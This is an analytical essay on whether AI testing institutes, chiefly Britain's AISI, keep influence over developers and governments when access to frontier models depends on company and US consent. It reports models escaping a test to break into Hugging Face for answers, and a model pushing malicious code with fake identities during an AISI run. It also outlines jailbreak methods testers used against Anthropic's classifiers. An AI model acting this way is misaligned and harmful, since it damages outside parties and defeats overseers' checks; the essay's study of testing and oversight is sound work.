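# Can AI testing institutes keep influence when their country lacks access to the models?

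## Who tests advanced AI models and who controls them

An AI evaluation institution, or institute for short, is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Britain set up the first institute in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have followed. American companies make most of the strongest models, and a foreign institute gets access to one before release only if the company agrees and the US government does not object. In 2026 the US government interrupted that access twice, in June by a legal order and in September by a request.

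### What an institute tests, and when

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well on huge amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the label moves to newer models as the technology improves.

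Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September 2026 that frontier models can use digital tools and complete long tasks with little human help once given a task. He cited a British test result from May, which found that the length of cyber task these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year. A government therefore learns little about this year's models from tests of last year's, which is a large part of why institutes want early access to each new one.

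The dangers that institutes look for have changed less than the models have. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding document, added the risk that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), still researches most of these dangers. Its staff study how much a model can help with a cyber attack, whether it could copy itself or manipulate people, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and how people could keep control of a model that does not.

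Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe four kinds of test:

- Automated assessments run a model through large sets of tasks and score the results.
- Red-teaming puts experts in the attacker's place, where they try to draw harmful output from the model.
- Uplift studies measure how much more people can do with the model's help, for instance whether a novice who has it gets further with a dangerous procedure than a novice who does not.
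- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal, and record how far it gets alone.

Testers have to assess a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. A model may be able to break into a network but refuse to do it, and anyone who finds a way around the refusal can then use that ability. Testers would miss this risk if they studied only refusals, but they also have to test the safeguards to learn how hard the model is to misuse.

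AISI does not certify any model as safe, as Kore and Dhawan point out, and there are good reasons not to. They cite a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. A poor score may also mean only that the testers stopped too soon. In July 2026 AISI cautioned that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model's hacking ability if they test it on a small computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

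Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases a model to customers, when the developer can still retrain it, add a filter or postpone the launch. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the purpose was to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. Once the model is on sale, an institute can test it as any customer can. The *Fourth progress report* of the AI Security Institute (AISI) records that it did this in April 2024, testing publicly available models on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous action. Late findings still have some use, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it after launch. But customers, including malicious ones, will have had the faulty version in the meantime.

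An institute that tests a model before release has privileged access, meaning access that is earlier or deeper than ordinary customers get, or that has safeguards removed.

Even pre-deployment testing can come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of hacking ability, its models had exploited an unknown flaw in the test system, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, and an institute that first gets access shortly before launch misses that period.

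### The British institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government formed in April 2023. Kore and Dhawan write that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to promise access to their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, focused its work more narrowly on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

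Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Prime Minister Andy Burnham then abolished the department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that AISI would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while the business department took charge of AI investment and infrastructure. The move brought the testers closer to the prime minister but left them in a different department from the officials who try to attract AI companies to Britain, although Narayan is a minister in both.

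The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It had a little over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026, it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan (2026) in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. That same month, the finance ministry promised an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This is a total, so it can't be added directly to the annual £66 million. DSIT reported in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

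AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable but noted that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, the committee wrote, does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. It listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten gaps in British policy.

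Ministers have come close to legislating before. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records an earlier promise to place AISI "on a statutory footing", but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, which falls short of a power to compel them. One argument against such powers, made in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, is that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. This argument has force while AISI depends on companies' trust, but it is less relevant to the committee's complaint, because Parliament could give testers a right to see models and leave decisions about release to someone else.

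For now the government opposes making testing mandatory. In July Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually play a role, but noted that AISI already received recent core models before deployment from developers including Google DeepMind. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in a BBC interview in December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone.

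A cyber security bill, still before Parliament at the end of November, could change AISI's access to models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October as a way for government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a new clause in the bill as giving government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is a critic's reading, and it is much broader than Telecompaper's. Under either reading, further regulations and a consultation with industry would have to follow, so AISI's access still depends on consent.

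### Institutes elsewhere

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, dropping "safety" a few months after Britain had removed the word from its own institute's name.

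The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and carries out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Kore and Dhawan note that the office has a safety unit, so one organisation handles both technical evaluation and enforcement. Unlike AISI, the office has legal powers over developers that offer their models in the EU.

Japan opened an institute in early 2024. Singapore gave the task to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. France created a national institute in 2025 that coordinates existing state laboratories and agencies.

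### Where the developers are

The Commons committee found that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. How much this hampers a foreign institute depends on how a company releases its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google, also in California, keep their leading models closed. Customers send requests to a model running on computers that the company controls, and receive answers. Unless the company arranges it, outsiders cannot inspect the parameters, remove the safeguards or use the model before launch. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American, and being in the same city gives AISI no legal claim on DeepMind's models.

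Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. DeepSeek and Alibaba have done so for several generations of models. OpenAI, an American company, also published two open-weight models in 2025, though it kept its strongest ones closed.

Once an open-weight model is released, an institute can study it without anyone's permission, as deeply as its skill and computing budget allow. But the developer cannot recall copies already on other people's machines, so the testers' findings come too late to change those copies. The committee expects Chinese models to spread widely, perhaps deep into the British economy, because they are cheap and easy to use. With these models, British testers have more trouble getting flaws fixed than getting access. Access is a problem with closed models, above all the American ones.

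### Host state and home state

Each test of a foreign model involves two governments. The host state funds and houses the institute, and the home state is the country whose law governs the developer. When AISI tests an OpenAI model, Britain is the host state and the United States is the home state. Britain pays the testers and supplies their computers, OpenAI decides whether to give them access and on what terms, and the US government can forbid OpenAI to grant access or press it to wait. When CAISI tests the same model, the United States is both host and home state, so the testers' access doesn't depend on a foreign government.

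The Cabinet Office announcement *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". British ministers could not have arranged these evaluations just by instructing their own institute.

An institute first needs the consent of the developer, which holds the model. A company may want skilled outsiders to find faults before criminals do, but it may also want to protect its secrets or its launch date. The home state has its own security to consider and can ask to see the model first. The host state's cooperation isn't guaranteed either, even though it created the institute, because it wants other things from the same companies. The October package that gave AISI its £120 million also included a biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI, Anthropic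 and others are to support, in part with up to £200 million of free use of AI models. A government in that position may hesitate to press a developer hard, and Reynolds's objection to mandatory tests shows the same caution. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that, at the end of November, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models.

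Any of the three can therefore weaken the arrangement, and the institute controls none of them. Can it still influence developers and governments when one of the three withdraws?

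## What access to a model includes

A developer can grant some parts of access and withhold others. It decides when testing starts and how long it lasts, how much of the model's internal workings testers can inspect, and whether they get a version without safeguards. It also decides which internal documents they can read, whether they can talk to its engineers, and what they may publish. Two institutes with access before release may therefore learn very different amounts.

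One part of access can rarely replace another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. Testers who have every document about the model but can only send it requests will probably still miss the backdoor.

### How far testers can see into the model

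In late 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together developers, testers and security experts to discuss the risks of outside access. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sorts access into three levels taken from Charnock and colleagues. The report is about private testers, not government bodies, but the levels fit an institute equally well because they describe what anyone can do with a model.

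| Level | What the testers get | What it helps them find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | They send requests, read the answers and see basic documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Grey-box | They also see some internal data and can train the model further on examples they choose | Rare behaviour, and abilities that the model does not normally show |
| White-box | They see all the parameters, the model's internal activity, its training data and detailed development records | Hidden behaviour that requests alone would probably miss |

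Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the requests a model might receive, so their results depend heavily on how inventive they are. They also have trouble measuring how often a model gives rare answers. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. Suppose it gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks a thousand times will probably never see that answer, while a grey-box tester can calculate its likelihood from the model's probabilities.

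Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that earlier training had suppressed, and it gives them a better idea of the worst the model could do.

White-box access adds gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Testers can use gradients to search for an attack step by step instead of guessing. Testers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is hiding an ability during the test. The evidence that these methods work comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside testers had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

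There is no agreement on which level of access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not define the term. Hurel and colleagues found that the meaning of "adequate" access varies with the developer's practices, the tester's methods and any private agreement between them. RUSI's June 2026 commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that official phrases such as "trusted partner" and "preview access" don't correspond to any technical level.

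The three-level scheme still leaves some confusion. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the model's raw reasoning (the working text it produces before an answer) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as black-box access. Hurel and colleagues use the same labels but classify both as grey-box access. A developer and an institute could therefore agree on black-box access but disagree about whether the testers may read the reasoning. The reasoning matters because it can help show whether a model failed a task or avoided it.

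### Versions without safeguards

To measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, testers can use a helpful-only model, a version the developer has not trained to refuse. The developer can also switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content. Testers can then restore the safeguards one at a time to see which stops an attack.

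Companies differ in how much of this they offer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers using their public documents and survey answers. Its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave at least one outside tester of GPT-5 a helpful-only or base version with no filters. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind only switched off the filters, so its testers would still have met any refusals that came from the model's training. The comparison lists no outside testing before release for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

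### Documents, engineers and publication

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for source code, training data and internal test results. The paper keeps this separate from the three levels of access because a company can share its files without opening up the model, or the reverse.

Documents help testers decide what to test. If they know how a filter works, they can test its likely gaps, and if they know which dangerous subjects the training data covered, they can guess what the model learned. Internal results also let testers check the company's claims. A company that tests a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it would be after a successful attack, and full test records would show whether the safeguards were on. Developers sometimes offer much less. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR,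 a nonprofit tester, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

The developer's engineers can answer questions that the documents don't cover. If a result looks odd, they may be able to tell the testers whether it is a real flaw or a mistake in the test setup. They can also repair a flaw while testing is still under way, so the testers can attack the repair.

If testers have no right to publish, customers and other governments may have only the developer's word for the results. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of GPT-5 could publish freely about their work on the released model, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before release. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system card, the report a developer issues with a new model. Google DeepMind's own staff wrote up the outside tests of Gemini 2.5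 Pro and did not name the testers. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported the most liberal rule, under which testers could publish without approval once the model was released.

### What Anthropic gave government testers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) described about a year of work with the American and British institutes. Much of it concerned the company's constitutional classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests.

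Anthropic let the testers try early versions of the classifiers before deploying them. It supplied models with protection ranging from none to the full set, so that the testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. It also shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and detailed rules about which requests it prohibited. During the most important phases, Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day.

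The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, so when a request was blocked, they could tell whether a change of wording had brought it closer to getting through, and keep adjusting it. An ordinary attacker learns only that the request was blocked.

This work led to several changes in Anthropic's defences:

- The testers got past the classifiers by adding false notes, for instance that a human had already reviewed the exchange. Anthropic patched the flaw.
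- They built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.
- They disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters, and Anthropic improved its detection of hidden content.
- They broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces spread through a longer passage, and Anthropic adjusted its filters.

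The testers also wrote software that made repeated small improvements to a weak jailbreak until it became a strong universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

The company was describing its own repairs, and it gave no figures for how much harder the new defences were to break. But both governments supported the outline of its account. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, also credited the joint work with concrete security improvements at both companies.

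Anthropic's list of what it provided goes well beyond black-box access, but it does not include the models' parameters or internal activity. An institute without white-box access can apparently still get a developer to rebuild a defence if the institute has unprotected models, good documents and enough time.

### When testing starts and how long it lasts

Testing a single new model usually takes much less than a year. Starting early gives the developer more time to fix problems, but the model may change before release. AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, for example, used an early snapshot. Waiting for the final version lets testers examine what customers will get but leaves little time to fix it. OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and final candidates of GPT-5, but the testers finished only after the company had put the model into broad internal use. An institute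 can also miss pre-release testing entirely. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that this happened to AISI with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in 2026.

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the longest test of GPT-5 lasted two to three weeks, and the longest test of Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted three to five. In three weeks or less, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

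The following calculation is an illustration, with invented figures. Suppose a safeguard has one flaw, which takes 200 expert-hours to find on average. Suppose also that discovery is random: as long as the flaw remains hidden, every further hour of work has the same chance of revealing it. The chance of finding it within *h* hours is then

1 − exp(−*h*/200)

where exp(−*h*/200) is the chance that all *h* hours pass without success. One expert who works for a week puts in about 40 hours and has an 18% chance of finding the flaw. Five experts put in 200 hours in the same week, which raises the chance to 63%. If they continue for three weeks, they reach 600 hours and 95%.

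Finding nothing in 40 hours is weak evidence that the flaw is absent, because the testers had an 82% chance of finding nothing even if the flaw existed. If they started out thinking a flaw was as likely as not, they should now put the probability at 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 1), or 45%. After 600 hours with no finding, the probability would be about 5%.

A starting estimate of 50% for the chance of a flaw is probably too low. The AI Security Institute said in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Testers who started at 90% would still put the chance at 88% after 40 hours without finding a flaw.

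Stronger safeguards make short tests less informative. AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, at least for some kinds of harmful request. The UK government described this as a rise from minutes to several hours. If the average time needed to find a flaw rose by the same factor, from 5 hours to 200, a 40-hour test that had almost always found the flaw would miss it four times out of five. These figures are illustrative, and 200 hours is well above what AISI had measured by then.

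Real testing is less random than the formula assumes. Experts spend the first days setting up and get better as they learn how a system works, so a short test may do even worse than the formula predicts. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. If it cut the average time to success from 200 hours to 100, the chance of success within 40 hours would rise from 18% to 33%.

### The risk of theft and leaks

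Developers have good reason to worry about who has access to their models. Hurel and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its parameters, ended up on a public file-sharing network. They rate the risk of theft as high when testers can read a model's parameters and medium when testers have only black-box access, because someone who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation on them. They consider permission to alter the model the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. These ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats behind them are hypothetical.

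Meta had let the files leave its control, but a developer can avoid this by keeping the parameters on its own servers and letting testers run their analyses through a restricted connection, with logged activity and accounts that expire automatically. For the most sensitive work, it can bring the testers into its offices. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer grey-box access safely in this way, although it would take up staff time. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, also favour matching the precautions to the type of access over a blanket restriction. The LLaMA leak is a strong argument against handing over copies of a model, but much less so against letting testers study it on the developer's machines.

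Besides theft, there is a danger that a model will act against outsiders during a test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in July 2026 in which AISI gave seven models open access to the internet. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do because the developers trusted it as a tester. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

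The AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to track the tests in real time. It has since begun adding such monitoring and tightening control over internet access. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 1 October post about the security changes AISI had made and the work that remained.

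The incident did not require grey-box or white-box access, so it does not show that either is too dangerous. The models had an internet connection and no cyber classifiers, and Charnock and colleagues count switching off classifiers as part of black-box access. Developers can still fairly ask an institute to prove that its security is good enough before they remove safeguards for it.

Keeping the model on the developer's servers best protects the company's secrets, but it also makes it easy to shut foreign testers out. The developer can close the connection at any time, by its own choice or on its government's orders, without having to recover any files.

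## What influence means for a testing institute

An institute has influence when its work changes what someone decides. A company might rewrite a filter or postpone a launch, or a government agency might warn hospitals about a new kind of attack.

This definition leaves out much respectable work. Suppose testers report 40 flaws to a developer that would have found 30 of them itself before launch. Only the other 10 count as influence. A test can also be worth having without changing any decision, because it confirms that a model is about as dangerous as its developer believed. But testers can have influence even when they find little, because a company that expects skilled testers may strengthen its safeguards before they arrive.

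Nobody can observe what would have happened without the institute, so evidence of its influence has to be indirect. Useful evidence includes whether the decision-maker already knew about the problem, what it did after hearing from the institute, and what other reasons it had to act.

### Four kinds of influence

An institute can influence developers, its own government, other institutes and the public.

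| Kind of influence | Activity alone | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix a model | Testers report a flaw | The developer did not know about the flaw and repairs it |
| The host government acts | Officials receive a briefing | An agency changes its advice, spending or rules and gives the finding as a reason |
| Other institutes adopt methods | Foreign testers attend a workshop | They use the method in their own tests |
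| Public debate gains evidence | A newspaper mentions a result | People use the result to check or revise a claim |

AISI's clearest success with methods is its testing software, which several other institutes use. It also influenced the public debate over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered all the public evidence it could find to settle the question. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn used AISI's results to check the company's claims and stressed that the testers could not tell whether the model would defeat well-defended systems. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, so a public body's test gave readers independent evidence that the company could not provide.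 But it is hard to trace a change in public opinion to one test. It is easier to check whether developers fixed problems or the host government acted.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best evidence of repairs comes from Anthropic, which changed its defences in several ways after testers from Britain's AISI and America's CAISI broke through them. The company could tell whether it had already found those flaws, and it credited the testers. But AISI shares that credit with CAISI, and Anthropic's own staff might have found some of the flaws later.

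The evidence for AISI's record as a whole is much thinner. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT listed models tested, access agreements and staff numbers, and called the publication of AISI's trends report a key achievement. These are all activities rather than results. DSIT put AISI's work under the heading "technology you can trust", and its only indicator for that heading was the share of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content online, which was 66% in the middle of 2025. AISI could do its job well or badly without changing this figure, because it tests for things like hacking ability and help with weapons.

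The published counts, including the dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention, are of flaws found. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the institute had helped to fix vulnerabilities, but the counts he gave were of those found. There were dozens found with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 in an exercise in which people attacked AI agents. The gap suggests that the two numbers measure different things. Thousands of successful attacks may exploit the same weakness, and one repair might stop them all.

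AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold rise in the effort needed to jailbreak models. The rise shows that safeguards have improved, but AISI's testing was only one possible cause. OpenAI attributes the greater resistance of its GPT-6 Astra model to new training techniques as well as to jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. AISI and the developers could largely settle how much AISI's testing contributed by publishing, for each flaw, when AISI reported it, when the developer fixed it and whether the developer already knew about it.

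### The Mythos Preview evaluation

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited who could use it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company gave it to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations, so they could secure their own systems. The US government and AISI also had access, but most other governments did not.

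AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million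 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the range had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

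These results were out of date within about five weeks. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reported that AISI tested a newer version of the model in May, and that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally good, the older one would get 3 or fewer of their 9 successes in 20 attempts about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

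It is unclear which decisions AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview changed. It can't be the reason Anthropic restricted the model, because Anthropic had announced the restrictions before AISI published. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, which was already good advice before Mythos Preview existed.

Interest from other governments becomes influence only when it leads them to do something differently. The evaluation attracted interest. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters at the end of April that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us", according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners and promised guidance on testing in July. The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an agreement with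 its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany in June. However, Kendall had an interest in praising her department's institute, and AISI had already made agreements with France and the United States in early 2024. The evaluation may have hastened the new agreements, but their timing alone doesn't show that it did.

### Zero Energy and the advice that followed

In April AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they would not show differences between the strongest models. It then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted way in, so the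 models had to find a route the builders had not intended. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the builders analysed likely threats to the network and put its design through a security review.

AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards switched off. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

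| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this range, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only about 5% of the time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

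OpenAI learned little from AISI's results that it didn't already suspect. The company's "Critical" rating covers models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that its own preliminary tests could not rule out a Critical rating. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI rated it Critical at its launch a few days later. OpenAI may have taken AISI's results into account, but after its experience with the earlier model it would probably have chosen the same rating without them.

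The effect on the British government is easier to see. On 1 December, the day AISI published, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called AISI's result a significant step up. The NCSC gave this finding as its reason for telling organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

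The NCSC might have issued a similar warning without the test. It had published advice with AISI in the spring on how defenders should prepare for frontier AI, and OpenAI's own rating was public. The test most likely affected the timing and urgency of the warning. There is no evidence yet that organisations now install updates faster, and the advice won't make anyone safer until they do.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also had a smaller, more concrete effect. It reports that its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of its own research platform for faulty settings, and that they found and fixed several. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which handles threats across British departments, published a similar exercise done with AISI's help. A competent security team might have found the faults by other means.

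### The argument that influence depends on consent

If AISI's influence comes from tests like these, it looks fragile. The argument has four premises:

1. An institute's influence comes from knowing things about new models that others do not know.
2. Only privileged access gives it that knowledge in time.
3. Developers can refuse access.
4. The home state can refuse it too.

Therefore the institute's influence lasts only while the developer and the home state both consent.

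Zero Energy casts some doubt on the first premise. OpenAI already suspected that its models had reached the Critical level, yet the NCSC issued its warning when AISI published. Officials may trust their own testers more than a company that is selling the model, so an institute can have influence by confirming others' claims. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could also gain influence by helping British testing firms grow and, because it belongs to neither AI superpower, by acting as an honest broker on technical questions.

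But trust does not entirely replace knowledge. The NCSC had reason to believe AISI because AISI had run the models itself. AISI also found something that another outside tester had not. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack in one set of tests but did not break into fully hardened targets. The two teams used different targets, so their results may be compatible, but officials who had only Irregular's assessment would have had less reason for alarm. Exclusive knowledge is therefore an important source of influence, but contrary to the first premise, it is not the only one.

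The weak point of the second premise is "in time", because the deadline depends on the decision being made. Test results can affect a launch only if the developer has them beforehand, but defenders can still use them afterwards. The NCSC's warning came about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. An institute could also warn defenders by testing open-weight models, which it can do without permission. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

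A lag of that length is costly when abilities grow quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of *m* months multiplies the length by

2^(*m*/4.7)

which gives 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. Testers who relied on open-weight models would therefore be studying systems that could handle tasks only about a third to a half as long as those the best closed models could manage. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outran the trend, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. Averages can also hide sudden changes. Testers who had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that Zero Energy was secure against AI, and its successor solved every run that finished.

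AISI also needed the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't arrange. So the second premise is close to true for launch decisions and for measuring the strongest closed models. It is much weaker for general advice to defenders, who should patch their systems whether the frontier is four months ahead or seven.

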